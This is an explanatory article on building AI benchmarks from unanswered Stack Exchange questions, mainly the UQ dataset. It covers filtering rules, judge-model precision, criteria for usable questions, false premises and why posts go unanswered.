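# Building AI evaluation sets from unsolved questions on question-and-answer sites

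## Why unanswered questions are used to test AI models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring attempts at them. Researchers run a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text) on the tasks and use the score to compare it with other models. Most benchmarks work like school exams. Whoever writes the questions also writes an answer key, which lists the known correct answers, and a program or a person marks the model's replies against it.

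Some newer benchmarks have no answer key because nobody involved knows the answers. One source of questions for them is Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites where millions of posts have never received a satisfactory reply. The most fully developed example is UQ (Unsolved Questions), a set of 500 posts that Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) picked from about 3 million.

### Why exams wear out

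In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models score near the highest result anyone has reached on it. They measure how close the top scores are with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap (roughly, the difference that chance alone would produce on a test of that length). The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error and close to 0 when the gap is much larger.

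Of the 60 text benchmarks examined, 29 scored 0.7 or more. Age and length were the most consistent predictors of saturation, with older benchmarks tending to be more saturated and longer ones less. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is saturated. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores for six recent models on the "Diamond" subset, all between 92.6% and 96.0%. Harder exams have delayed saturation somewhat. Experts wrote Humanity's Last Exam to be extremely difficult for models, and the best score at launch was 8.3%. By February 2026 it was 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), and OpenAI's page lists a score of 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 with tools such as web search.

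*RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls the usual benchmark design obsolete. That design used text-only tasks that were easy to mark and took a human expert a few hours. One replacement it recommends is to test models on problems that people have tried and failed to solve.

### Difficulty and realism

Nie and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different argument. They want a benchmark to be both difficult for the best models and realistic, meaning that its questions resemble ones people ask and want answered. They argue that existing benchmarks sacrifice one of these qualities for the other.

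Exam writers have to know the answers to their questions, so to stay ahead of improving models, they must look for increasingly contrived questions that users would be unlikely to ask. Models soon do well on benchmarks drawn from ordinary use, such as Natural Questions, which uses Google searches, and WildBench, which uses public chatbot logs, because people mostly ask common questions that are easy to put into words. When the public both submits the questions and votes on the replies, interested parties can also manipulate the results.

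Unsolved questions seem to avoid the trade-off between difficulty and realism. They are hard, since the people who saw them could not answer them, and realistic, since somebody wanted to know the answer. A correct answer is also worth having beyond its use in ranking models. Unlike with exam questions, a model cannot have memorised the answer, because nobody has written it down.

Unanswered questions tend to be difficult and realistic, but UQ itself contains exceptions to both tendencies. Nie and colleagues concede that some questions may lack an answer only because few capable people looked at them, and that others were hard only because they once required a long web search. The argument for realism fails for most questions on Puzzling, a Stack Exchange site that supplied eight of UQ's 500 questions. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that people who post there almost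 always know the answer already and are setting a challenge, which makes an unanswered puzzle more like an exam question.

It is also unclear how much artificiality harms an exam. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that benchmark scores correlate strongly even across subjects that look unrelated. If that also holds between contrived and natural questions, a contrived exam will still rank models in roughly the right order. But it can't do so once every model scores 95%, so saturation is a better reason than artificiality to stop using exams.

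A test made of unsolved questions may be so hard that every model fails it, which makes it no better for comparing models than a test they all pass. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that UQ had little power to rank models at its release, when most of them solved few questions or none.

In 2026, several groups built test sets from unsolved problems that did not come from question-and-answer sites. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 82 unresolved problems from the mathematics and theoretical physics literature. Four language models judged the attempts without reference solutions, and the best system had a mean solve rate of 14.0%. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) combines 90 problems that are still open with 110 that stayed open into 2026 but have since been solved, so attempts at those 110 can be checked against known solutions. Epoch AI includes only open mathematics problems whose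 solutions a program can check.

These collections are small, and experts must assemble them carefully. A question-and-answer site has far more posts on far more subjects, and shows how readers reacted to each one.

### How Stack Exchange works

The network grew out of Stack Overflow, a site for programmers that opened in 2008. Each site covers one subject, such as physics, cryptography or science fiction, and has its own users and rules about what belongs there. A user posts a question with a title, a body and a few tags, which are keywords naming the topic. Other users can answer the question or comment on it, but the site does not count comments as answers. The site counts each post's views. Users vote questions and answers up or down, and the net vote is upvotes minus downvotes. The asker can also mark one answer as "accepted", which Stack Overflow's *OK, Now Define "Answered"* (2008)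 describes as a simple social convention by which the asker responds to the answerer.

Users earn reputation points when others upvote their posts, and these points unlock privileges. The Simons Foundation's *The Global Math Commons* (2011) describes the rules at the time on MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians. An upvote earned 10 points and an accepted answer 15. Users needed 15 points to upvote and 100 to downvote a question, and each downvote took a point from the voter. At 3,000 points they could vote to close a question, and at 10,000 they could delete closed ones. Votes therefore come from people who have already taken part in the site, and readers are more likely to pass over a question than to downvote it.

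Experienced users and elected moderators close questions that break a site's rules, and closed questions can't receive new answers. A closed question can therefore have no answers for a decade even if it is easy, which matters to anyone collecting unanswered questions. Duplicates of existing questions are also closed quickly, according to *Reading about Math on Stack Exchange*, on the personal blog Red Green Code. On Puzzling, Sharma and colleagues counted 2,694 closed questions out of 30,526, or 8.8%.

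Stack Overflow's *The Horror of No Answer* (2010) gives the network's official definition of an unanswered question as one with no *upvoted* answer, so a question with three answers still counts if nobody has voted for any of them. Here, the term means a question with no answers at all. In 2010, Stack Overflow had more than a million questions, of which about 40,000 were more than 120 days old and had no answers. The company expected some of these to be too obscure, too narrow or unanswerable, and it blamed part of the growth in unanswered questions on its home page, which had not kept up with the volume of new posts.

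An *open* question is one that nobody is known to have answered, on the site or anywhere else. Open questions are much rarer than unanswered ones, and most of the work in building a set like UQ is picking them out.

Two of the network's sites cover general mathematics, and an unanswered post means something different on each. *Mathematics* is for people studying the subject at any level, and it accepts questions about courses and textbooks. *MathOverflow* is for research-level questions, the kind that come up when reading or writing articles, according to the help pages quoted in *What is the intended difference between MathOverflow and Mathematics* (2015). MathOverflow's founders wanted specific, answerable questions smaller than a research programme.

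Martin and Pease (2013), in *What does mathoverflow tell us about the production of mathematics?*, found that 90% of a sample of MathOverflow questions had received a full or partial answer. A question that has gone unanswered there for years is therefore an exception, since many specialists use the site. On *Mathematics*, such a question may have been overlooked among the many coursework questions. The two sites supply 308 of UQ's 500 questions, 200 of them from MathOverflow.

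### Test sets built from answered posts

Earlier researchers used question-and-answer sites as a source of answers. Sharma et al. cite Hoogeveen et al. (2015), who used Stack Exchange content to study community question answering, and Yin et al. (2018), Lai et al. (2023) and Shah et al. (2024), who used Stack Overflow for work on code generation and coding assistance.

*Puzzling-Bench*, which appeared after UQ, shows how simple it is to build a test set from questions that already have answers. Sharma and colleagues started with every question in an archive of the Puzzling site, about a sixth of them tagged as mathematics. They removed the closed questions and another 4,054 that had no accepted answer, which left 23,777 puzzles, or 77.9% of the archive. They did not check whether each post was a good question.

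A model is scored by comparing its reply with a short reference answer taken from the accepted answer. Exact text matching identifies only 45% to 60% of the replies ultimately counted as correct, because a right answer can take many forms. A language model, given the reference answer, judges the replies that don't match exactly.

An accepted answer is good evidence on Puzzling because the asker already knew the solution. One of the benchmark's authors, familiar with the site, estimates that about 99% of accepted answers there are correct. On most other sites, the asker did not know the answer, so acceptance shows only that the reply satisfied them.

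An accepted answer gives the marker something to compare replies with and shows that at least one other person understood the question and found it answerable. The 4,054 posts that Sharma and colleagues discarded provide neither, and Nie and colleagues start with posts of this kind. They have to establish by other means that a question is well-defined, meaning that experts would read it the same way and could agree on what would count as a correct answer. Then they have to judge replies without knowing the right answer.

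### From 3 million posts to 500

Nie and colleagues chose 80 Stack Exchange sites by hand, downloaded their unanswered questions and narrowed them down in three stages. First, they applied fixed rules to each post's metadata, such as its age, views and votes. Language models then assessed whether each remaining question was clear, hard, answerable and objective. Finally, human reviewers chose which questions to keep.

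| Stage | Posts left | Share of previous stage | Share of original pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download from 80 sites | about 3,000,000 | – | 100% |
| Rule filters | 33,916 | 1.13% | 1.13% |
| Question judges | 7,685 | 22.66% | 0.26% |
| Human review | 500 | 6.51% | 0.02% |

About one post in 6,000 survived, and the final set had questions from only 35 of the 80 sites. Applying rules first, then models, then experts makes financial sense, since a rule is almost free to apply, a model call costs a little and an expert's time costs a lot. It also means that the rules, the crudest filter, removed almost 99% of the pool before any model or person had considered whether the questions were good.

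The starting figure of 3 million probably includes posts that already had answers, since one of the rules removes such posts. The count most likely follows the network's official definition of "unanswered" and includes posts whose answers had no upvotes.

### Judges, precision and recall

A language model acts as a judge when someone asks it to evaluate a text against a set of criteria. Researchers adopted this method because many replies vary too much for exact matching and human markers are slow. Early tests were encouraging but mixed. Nie and colleagues note that GPT-4 agreed with human raters about 80% of the time, but that its verdicts could change with the position and length of the replies.

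How much to trust a judge model depends on its task. In *Puzzling-Bench*, the judge only decides whether two answers are equivalent, and three judge models agreed on 95% to 97% of verdicts. UQ has two harder tasks for models. A *question judge* assesses whether a question is suitable for the test. An *answer validator*, which may be one model or a chain of model calls, tries to reject wrong answers without having the correct one.

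Three quantities describe how well any such filter works. The *base rate* is the share of items that are good before the filter runs. *Recall* is the share of the good items that the filter accepts. *Precision* is the share of accepted items that are good.

Suppose a pool holds 10,000 posts and 100 of them are good, a base rate of 1%. A filter accepts 80 of the good posts and wrongly accepts 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Its recall is 80%. It has accepted 575 posts in all, so its precision is 80/575, or about 14%. The filter turns away 95% of the bad posts, and yet roughly six in every seven that it lets through are bad, simply because there were so many bad ones to begin with. In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and a share *f* of bad items wrongly accepted:

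precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

A second filter of the same quality, applied to those 575 posts, keeps 64 of the good ones and about 25 of the bad, which raises precision to 72%. Precision is this high because the first filter had already raised the base rate of good posts from 1% to 14%. However, recall falls to 64% for the two filters together.

This argument for filtering in stages assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to accept posts that only sound deep, the second will remove far fewer of the 495 than calculated.

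The number of questions left after each stage of UQ's filtering doesn't determine any of these three quantities. A pipeline that kept 500 posts at random would produce the same counts. To estimate precision, experts have to check the questions that UQ kept, and to estimate recall, someone has to read a sample of the millions it rejected.

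## Deciding what counts as a usable question

Anyone who builds a test from unanswered posts should write down what makes a question good before filtering them. Otherwise, a question will count as good just because it passed the filters, such as by having many votes or a language model's approval.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 78.2% defined what they were measuring, though 47.8% of those definitions were contested. They advise builders to define the concept precisely, say what the definition leaves out, and measure its components separately. That last step applies here because "a good unsolved question" has at least six components.

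### Six properties

| Property | A question has it if |
|---|---|
| Clear wording | experts who read the post separately take it to be asking the same thing |
| Answerable in principle | a correct answer exists, and some proof, experiment or record could establish it |
| Objectively checkable | experts would agree on whether a proposed answer is correct, using evidence that anyone can inspect |
| Difficult for experts | specialists who spend a stated amount of time on it usually fail |
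| Difficult for models | named models, with stated tools and a stated number of attempts, usually fail |
| Open | a stated search, on a stated date, finds no correct answer on the site or anywhere else |

Checkability demands more than being well-defined, because experts must also be able to apply the standard for correct answers that they agree on.

Nie and colleagues assess questions on five criteria that roughly match the first five rows. They infer openness, which is not one of their criteria, mainly from the lack of answers on the original site.

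A question can have one of these properties and lack another. "What was the temperature in Athens at noon on the day Socrates died?" is clear, but nobody measured the temperature. "How large is London?" has a good answer on every reading (area or population, the city or the whole urban region) but no single answer until the asker picks a reading. Anyone could check in a minute whether three given positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³, but no such numbers exist, so a request to find some is checkable and unanswerable. Conversely, a question can have a true answer that only one person could recognise.

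Difficulty and openness are just as easy to confuse. Nearly any mathematician would fail to prove Fermat's Last Theorem unaided in a month, but it has not been an open problem since the 1990s. The question of how often the letter "e" appears in yesterday's local newspaper is probably open, but it is trivial to answer.

Experts and models find different things hard. A model with web search can read thousands of forum pages, which no specialist would have the patience to do, while a historian can take an afternoon to answer a question from an archive that nobody has scanned. Any claim that a question is hard for models also needs a date, since new models keep solving questions that older ones could not.

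UQ itself includes a question that was unanswered but not open. A user of the Science Fiction & Fantasy site wanted the title of a comic about astronauts on Jupiter's moon Europa. While analysing the dataset, Nie and colleagues identified it as "Time is Out of Joint", a 1971 story in the *Jeff Hawke* series. A website had already summarised the plot, so the only hard part was finding that summary.

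### Four posts from UQ

Nie and colleagues include several sample questions in their appendix. All of them passed every stage of UQ's filtering, but the four below vary widely in how well they meet the definitions.

#### The two-coloured plane

UQ's *A kaleidoscopic coloring of the plane* (2015) comes from MathOverflow. The asker wants to know whether someone could colour every point of the plane black or white so that every disc of radius 1, wherever it lies, is exactly half black by area. (Both colours must cover measurable sets, meaning sets that have a well-defined area.) Let *f* equal 1 at black points and −1 at white points. The condition is then that

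∫ *f* over *D* = 0, for every disc *D* of radius 1.

The asker points out that the problem is easy with squares in place of discs. On a chessboard of 1 × 1 squares, any 2 × 2 square whose sides are parallel to the board's sides covers equal amounts of black and white.

Mathematicians would all read this question the same way, and the answer is yes or no. An accepted answer has to include a proof, either that a particular colouring works or that no colouring can. A bare "yes" or "no" does not count, because a random guess would be right half the time. Several models replied "This is an open problem", which may be true but does not answer the question.

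The question needs no rewording, and even a seemingly minor edit could turn it from an unsolved problem into an exercise. If an editor dropped "of radius 1", so that the condition applied to discs of every size, the answer would be no, because by a standard theorem of Lebesgue, small enough discs around almost every point of a black region are almost entirely black. If an editor instead allowed shades of grey, so that *f* could take any value between −1 and 1, the answer would be yes. One of the model answers on UQ's site gives a one-line solution, *f*(*x*, *y*) = cos(*ρx*), where *ρ* ≈ 3.83 is the first positive zero of the Bessel function J₁.

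#### The quantum statistics of branes

Physicists classify identical particles by what happens to their quantum state when two of them swap places. The possibilities depend on how the particles' paths can wind around each other. A user of the Physics site asked what happens if branes, the extended objects of string theory, replace the particles. The user suspected that the answer involved a generalisation of topological quantum field theories, whose predictions do not change when space is stretched or bent. They also asked whether anyone had studied such generalised theories and what non-trivial examples there are for branes.

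Asking whether anyone has studied something is a request for references. One suitable paper would show that the answer is yes, but no search could prove that it is no, because the search may have missed a paper. It is also unclear which papers would be suitable, because the asker described the theories only as "something like a generalization" of known ones.

*Exotic String Statistics* (2006), a blog post older than Stack Exchange, discusses a paper on how loops of string can move around one another. A generous reader could treat that paper as a "yes", but a strict one could object that it stops short of the full generalisation. The request for examples is flawed because the asker has already supplied one and never says how many are enough or what makes one non-trivial.

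So the wording is not clear enough, and the answer can be checked only if it is a "yes" that everyone accepts. An accepted answer to the post as written would have to cite a paper and show that its theory matches the asker's description. A small rewording would not fix this. A testable version might name one type of brane, ask how the quantum amplitude changes when two of them swap places, and require a derivation. But that asks for a calculation, and the asker wanted an overview of a field. Anyone checking whether the question is open would also have to look beyond Stack Exchange, since PhysicsOverflow has a copy, *quantum statistics of branes*.

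#### The first road from Sweden to Finland

UQ includes a question from the History site, *What was the first overland road from Sweden to Finland?* (2020), which asks when and where the route was built. Commenters objected that "road" means little for earlier centuries without a definition, so the asker specified that it had to be deliberately built or developed, and in regional use. Hunting tracks that slowly grew into roads did not count, but tracks that merchants deliberately expanded between two towns did.

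The definition helps, but the question can still be read in several ways. GPT-5's answer on UQ's site dates the route to the 1630s, when it became an official postal road. An answer by OpenAI's o3 gives the early 1640s, when the road reached the border town of Tornio, and allows for a river crossing by ferry or over ice. Either model may have its facts wrong, but they are also dating different events. According to *Ostrobothnian Coastal Road*, a page by the Finnish postal museum Postimuseo, people built the road on the Finnish side slowly during the 17th and 18th centuries. If "first road" means a finished one, the date could be much later than either model's.

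The question is probably answerable, since the Swedish crown kept records of its roads, but experts could agree on every fact and still disagree about the answer. A modest rewording would remove most of that ambiguity: "By what year did a maintained road, passable by cart in summer and interrupted only by river ferries, run all the way from Umeå to Turku?" An accepted answer would be a year or a narrow range, supported by a map, ordinance or inspection report. However, the new wording might exclude the correct answer to the asker's original question, such as a rough road that merchants had opened earlier.

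#### The silver-haired girl

In UQ's *Looking for science fiction assassination story with mysterious girl* (2012), the asker wants to identify a short story they had read online five or six years before. In it, a man leaves a prison planet to assassinate a candidate for galactic president, then escapes from a space station with a girl who has silvery hair and multi-coloured skin.

The question is clearly worded and has exactly one correct answer, the story this person read. It is answerable as long as some copy or record of the story survives, which is less certain for fiction that may have appeared only on a website. The question is weakest on checkability, because if two stories fit the description, only the asker can say which is right, and their memory of the story is now almost 20 years old.

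Matching the details in the post is also poor evidence on its own that an answer is right, because whoever answers can repeat them. One model's answer on UQ's site matches the post almost point by point, including the silver hair and colour-shifting skin, but a human reviewer rejected it. An accepted answer should give the title, the author and where to find the text, with passages that contain the remembered details. The reviewer has to read those passages in the story itself.

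The Europa post was much easier to check because its asker remembered that the computer in the comic was called Aries, which is also its name in the website's plot summary. But the asker remembered "around five" astronauts, while the part of the summary that Nie and colleagues quote names three.

The obvious way to reword a post that asks for help identifying a story is to ask for *any* story with the listed features. Anyone could check an answer to that question, but if the asker misremembered a single feature, the story they read would not count as correct.

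### What rewording costs

Every edit by a benchmark builder makes a question a little less realistic, because the new wording is not the asker's. *MultiHoax* (2025), a set of questions with false premises, criticises an earlier method that altered existing questions by replacing the people or things they mention. The altered questions could read unnaturally, and it was sometimes unclear whether the new premise was false or impossible to verify.

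A less obvious problem with revising a question is that the evidence of difficulty applies only to the original wording. If 5,000 people viewed a post over eight years and none of them answered it, that is some reason to think the post is hard, but not that a revised version is, because nobody has seen it. The colouring problem shows how much the two versions can differ in difficulty.

A simple check on an edit is whether the old and new versions have the same correct answers. Fixing a typo or defining a symbol passes. The "any story" version of the silver-haired girl question fails, because each version has correct answers that would be wrong for the other. An edit that fails creates a new question, and the builder has to establish from scratch how hard it is and whether it is unsolved. The safest clarifications come from the asker, as in the road post, because the asker knows best what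 they meant to ask. Even then, only the time the question has gone unanswered since the edit is evidence that the clarified version is hard.

Even a sound question may be worth rewording, because models may have seen the original during training, perhaps along with comments that hint at the answer. XYBench, a benchmark that draws partly on Stack Overflow, lightly rewrites its posts for this reason, aiming to keep their content unchanged.

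### Questions that rest on a mistake

A clear question can still rest on a false premise. UQ prompts its question judge to reject posts with demonstrably false premises, but a judge can't be expected to do this reliably.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found a false premise in about 13%. Two earlier collections of natural questions had rates of 21% and 25%. With a sample of only 100, the true rate for chatbot questions could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%. The rate for unanswered posts may be higher or lower than that for chatbot questions. It could be higher because a false premise is one reason a post might never get an answer.

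Wang and colleagues also tested whether models could tell true premises from false ones. On questions about cancer, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with web search correctly rejected 96% of the false premises but accepted only 31% of the true ones. On simpler questions built from a database of facts, it accepted 76% of the true premises. If the cancer figures applied to 1,000 posts with one premise each, 130 of them false, using the model to filter the posts would remove about 125 with false premises and 600 with true ones.

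The models may do no better on hard unsolved questions than on the cancer questions, because they tended to reject whatever they could not prove, and the premises of research questions are often obscure. A person should review any premise that a model fails to confirm, and that failure alone should not disqualify the post.

Models make the opposite mistake and fail to reject false premises when the asker sounds sure. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) measured accuracy on false claims at five levels of presupposition, from none to strong. The accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, fell from 78.8% at the lowest level to 29.6% at the highest. A builder can reduce this effect by rewriting each premise as a neutral statement and checking it separately from the question.

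#### Mistaken approaches

Some posts contain only true statements but rest on a mistaken plan, which fact-checking won't catch. In what programmers call the XY problem, someone wants to achieve X, assumes that Y is the way to do it, and asks only about Y. A typical case is asking how to extract data from XML, a structured file format, using regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. The patterns break on nested data, so a program made for reading XML would work better.

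*XYBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2026, tests how models respond to 8,115 questions of this kind, including 1,557 from Stack Overflow and 184 from other Stack Exchange sites. On the Stack Overflow questions, five models focused on the asker's real goal in only 35% to 41% of their replies, compared with 55% for the top human answers. This suggests that a model judging questions will often accept a mistaken approach too, although Ai2 tested models only on answering them.

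In their paper on *XYBench*, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) added one line asking the model to correct any misconception, and the models identified misconceptions in 10 to 22 percentage points more of the Stack Overflow cases. When the models had to choose between two replies, they picked the one focused on the asker's real goal 71% to 84% of the time. A question judge therefore needs a separate instruction to look for a mistaken approach, since a general request to check the question's quality may not be enough.

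XYBench takes its Stack Overflow items from posts where someone mentioned the "XY problem" in an answer or comment, so it doesn't estimate how common the problem is among unanswered posts. It also relies on the best answers to identify what the asker wanted, and unanswered posts have no such answers. Even with those answers, human checkers found all five labels they examined correct in only 84 of 100 sampled Stack Overflow items, so inferring an asker's real goal from an unanswered post must be harder.

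Comments are the best substitute. If a commenter explains that the approach is wrong, the asker may be satisfied even though the post still counts as unanswered. UQ stores the comments with each question, but Nie and colleagues did not use them in filtering. A comment that calls a post an "XY problem" is only a warning, however. Yerukola and colleagues began with 1,780 Stack Overflow posts and dropped 223, mainly because a literal answer would have been good enough.

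#### Premises that become false

One of UQ's sample questions relied on an assumption that was reasonable when it was posted. A user of the Theoretical Computer Science site asked for a problem that no algorithm can solve in 2^o(*n*) time on inputs of *n* bits, "assuming ETH". A 2^o(*n*) running time is one that grows more slowly than every exponential 2^(*cn*) with *c* > 0. ETH, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, cannot be solved that fast relative to its number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation of ETH, which Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

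Anything follows from a false assumption, so every problem now satisfies the asker's condition as literally written. Deleting "assuming ETH" would restore a real question, but a much harder one. The asker preferred a problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and an unconditional proof for such a problem would also settle whether P equals NP. A post can therefore lose its value as a test question without anyone answering it, so anyone who reuses the set needs to recheck the premises of its questions.

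### A specification to adopt

Under the rules below, the colouring problem passes as it stands and the brane question fails. The road question needs its revised wording and must be checked again for difficulty and openness. The question about the silver-haired girl passes only if a reviewer can confirm the story from its text.

1. Two experts separately restate the question in one sentence. Keep it only if both restatements have the same correct answers.
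2. Before looking at any model's reply, write down what an accepted answer must contain, such as a proof, a date with a source, or a title with a passage from the text. A bare "yes" or "no" is not enough, and neither is "this is open".
3. Name the kind of proof, experiment or record that could settle the question. Reject it if one of the possible answers could never be established.
4. Make sure that someone other than the asker can check an answer.
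5. Read the comments, list what the asker takes for granted, including their choice of method, and check each item as a neutral statement. Send doubtful items to an expert.
6. Record which experts tried the question and for how long. Record separately which models tried it, with what tools, how many times and when.
7. Record where you looked for an existing answer, and the date.
8. Keep the original text and mark every edit. If an edit changes which answers are correct, treat the result as a new question and start again at rule 1.

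## Rule filters on age, views, votes and wording

No team of experts could check 3 million posts against a specification like that, so Nie and colleagues first filtered them with rules that a program could apply.

### Collecting the posts

They downloaded the posts through Stack Exchange's API, which lets programs request data from the sites. According to Stack Exchange, each request covers one site and returns at most 100 posts, without the question body unless the request is set to include it. *How API keys work FAQ* lists a daily limit of 300 requests per internet address, or 10,000 for a program with a registered key. Downloading 3 million posts therefore takes at least three days with a key and 100 days without one.

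The API has a separate list for each meaning of "unanswered". Stack Exchange's *Usage of /questions/no-answers GET* describes a list of posts with no answers, while its *Usage of /questions/unanswered GET* describes one that also includes posts whose answers have no upvotes. The longer list is better to download because it lets the builder see some of the posts that a zero-answer rule removes. The API can also filter posts by date and votes before sending them, but then the builder can't check the excluded posts for good questions. It is safer to download everything, save it with the date because views and votes keep changing, and apply the rules afterwards.

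Stack Exchange also releases bulk copies of its public posts, called data dumps. Since July 2024, anyone who downloads one from the company has had to agree not to train a large language model on it, according to heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*. Testing a model is not training it, but a dump may contain fake posts. The June 2025 dump contained bogus entries as watermarks, according to the listing for a community copy of the December 2025 dump (Stack Exchange, 2026), so a builder who works from a dump should check that each chosen post exists on the live site.

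All public posts carry a Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike (CC BY-SA) licence. Anyone may copy or change them, provided they give credit and release any adapted version on the same terms. Stack Exchange's *What is the license for the content I post?* lists version 2.5 for text before 8 April 2011, version 3.0 for text from then until 1 May 2018, and version 4.0 for anything later. Each revision of a post has its own licence version, so a builder should look it up on the post's timeline.

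Nie and colleagues name the source site, link to the original post, mark any edits or cuts and state the licence. Naming the asker too is safer, because the licence requires credit to authors who supply a name. Stack Overflow's *Attribution Required* (2009) adds that the credit must not suggest that the author endorses the use. Stack Exchange's *API Terms of Use* also require a visible statement that the content comes from the network.

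### The nine rules

UQ's full list has nine rules. The last two columns give examples of the mistakes that each one can make.

| Rule | What it stands in for | Good posts it removes | Bad posts it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 years old | Enough time for someone to answer | Hard questions from recent research | Old posts that no expert ever saw |
| At least 200 to 2,000 views, depending on the site | Attention | Questions in small specialist fields | Posts that many people reach through a common search phrase |
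| At least 5 to 75 net upvotes, depending on the site | Readers' judgement that the question is worthwhile | Questions that few voters understand | Vague questions on popular subjects |
| At most 5,000 views per net upvote | Interest among the people who saw it | Clear questions whose visitors mostly lack the reputation to vote | Generic posts with modest traffic |
| In the top 10% of the site's unanswered questions by votes | Quality relative to the rest of the site | Good questions just below the cut | The best of a weak lot |
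| No answers | Nobody has solved it | Open questions with one poor or partial answer | Posts that someone solved in a comment or on another site |
| No "why" in the title | An objective answer | "Why does this algorithm always halt?", which a proof could settle | "What is the best way to learn topology?" |
| No images in the body | A question that a text-only model can read | Posts with a picture that only repeats the text | Posts that link to an essential diagram |
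| No tags such as "homework", "advice", "policy" or "recommendation" | Relevance and objectivity | A factual question about the history of tax policy | Homework without the tag |

Some of these rules have little effect. A post with 5 net upvotes exceeds the limit on views per vote only if it has more than 25,000 views, and a post with 75 exceeds it only if it has more than 375,000. The "why" rule, as listed, checks for an English word, although UQ also draws on the Japanese and Russian versions of Stack Overflow.

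The list has no rule to remove closed posts, which can't receive new answers. A builder should add one unless the download already excludes them.

The zero-answer rule probably removes more good questions than any other rule. *Characterization and Prediction of Questions without Accepted Answers on Stack Overflow* (2021) covers more than 18 million questions, of which 8.6 million had no accepted answer by August 2019. About 6.6 million of those had at least one answer, so the rule would discard more than three quarters of the questions without an accepted answer. Most of the discarded questions are probably not open, because many askers get what they need and never return to accept an answer, but finding the open ones requires reading them.

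The no-answer rule also works against the rules on views and votes. The more people notice an open problem, the more likely one of them is to post a partial result or a bad guess, which permanently excludes the problem. Nie and colleagues accept this drawback because posts with no answers are more likely to be unsolved. A less strict rule would also admit posts whose answers have no upvotes, and the correctness of those answers would be checked in later stages.

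### Why thresholds differ by site

Sites differ in how many people visit, how freely they vote and how often they answer. *Technical Q&A Site Answer Recommendation via Question Boosting* (2022) found that about 14% of questions about the Python language on Stack Overflow had no answers, compared with between 19% and 22% of questions on Ask Ubuntu and Super User, two sites for computer users.

A single threshold would therefore be too strict on some sites and too loose on others. If the highest-voted unanswered post on a small site has 6 net upvotes, a minimum of 10 removes every unanswered post there, while the same minimum on a busy site may admit thousands of mediocre ones. Nie and colleagues vary the minimum number of views by a factor of 10 and the minimum number of votes by a factor of 15. Their paper gives only these ranges and a few figures for a special subset of 25 questions, which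 needed at least 75 net upvotes on Mathematics or 50 on MathOverflow. Anyone repeating the work from the paper alone would have to guess most of the thresholds.

Ranking posts within each site, as the top-10% rule does, avoids some of the guesswork. But it still favours older posts, which have had longer to collect votes, and it doesn't account for changes in a site's traffic.

Activity on a site can change greatly within a few years. Abdelaziz (2026), in *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It*, studied all 54,637 questions posted from 2016 to 2025 on the question-and-answer site for Ethereum, a blockchain platform. New questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the median wait for a first answer, among questions that got one, rose from 3.4 hours to 12.8. Going unanswered for two years is weaker evidence that a question is hard when people are leaving the site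 than when the site is at its peak. Comparing each post with others from the same site and year would partly correct for this.

### Why posts go unanswered

In 2013, Asaduzzaman, Mashiyat and colleagues, in *Answering Questions about Unanswered Questions of Stack Overflow*, read 400 posts that had gone at least a month without an answer, and assigned each one a single main reason. The commonest reasons were:

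- 21.75% had failed to attract an expert, often because of bad tags.
- 17% were too short, unclear or hard to follow.
- 12% were duplicates.
- 11.75% had askers who were impatient, inconsiderate or no longer responding.
- 9% were too hard, too specific or too time-consuming.

Fewer than one in ten posts in the sample went unanswered mainly because they were difficult, even though that category also included very specific and laborious questions. Some of the posts that failed to attract an expert may also have been hard, since several had more than five comments and still no solution. The percentages don't describe the whole site, because the sample included 100 posts from each of four years, while most unanswered posts were recent.

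In *Aren't Those Questions Interesting Enough?* (also 2013), Saha, Saha and Perry compared 300,164 unanswered Stack Overflow posts with answered ones, leaving out closed questions. Unanswered posts had a median of 83 views and a median net vote of 0, while answered posts had medians of 228 and 1. They also looked for topics that nobody on the site could handle, and found only 378 questions with a tag that never appeared on an answered post. They concluded that most unanswered questions were of little interest to the community.

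Their data cannot fully support that conclusion, because an answer also brings in visitors and voters, which may explain part of the gap in views and votes. Still, one of their counts supports UQ's approach. Only 89 of the unanswered posts had a net vote above 10, so popular posts without an answer were rare, and difficulty is one plausible reason they went unanswered.

In *Early Detection and Guidelines to Improve Unanswered Questions on Stack Overflow*, Mondal, Saifullah and colleagues (2021) used 4.8 million questions about four programming languages to train models that predict which posts will get no answer. The models used only facts available when a question was posted. The best model was right 79% of the time on a balanced test, where guessing would score 50%. The most useful predictors were the asker's reputation and how often questions with the same tags got answers. Tags may partly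 reflect difficulty, but an asker's reputation has little to do with how hard the question is.

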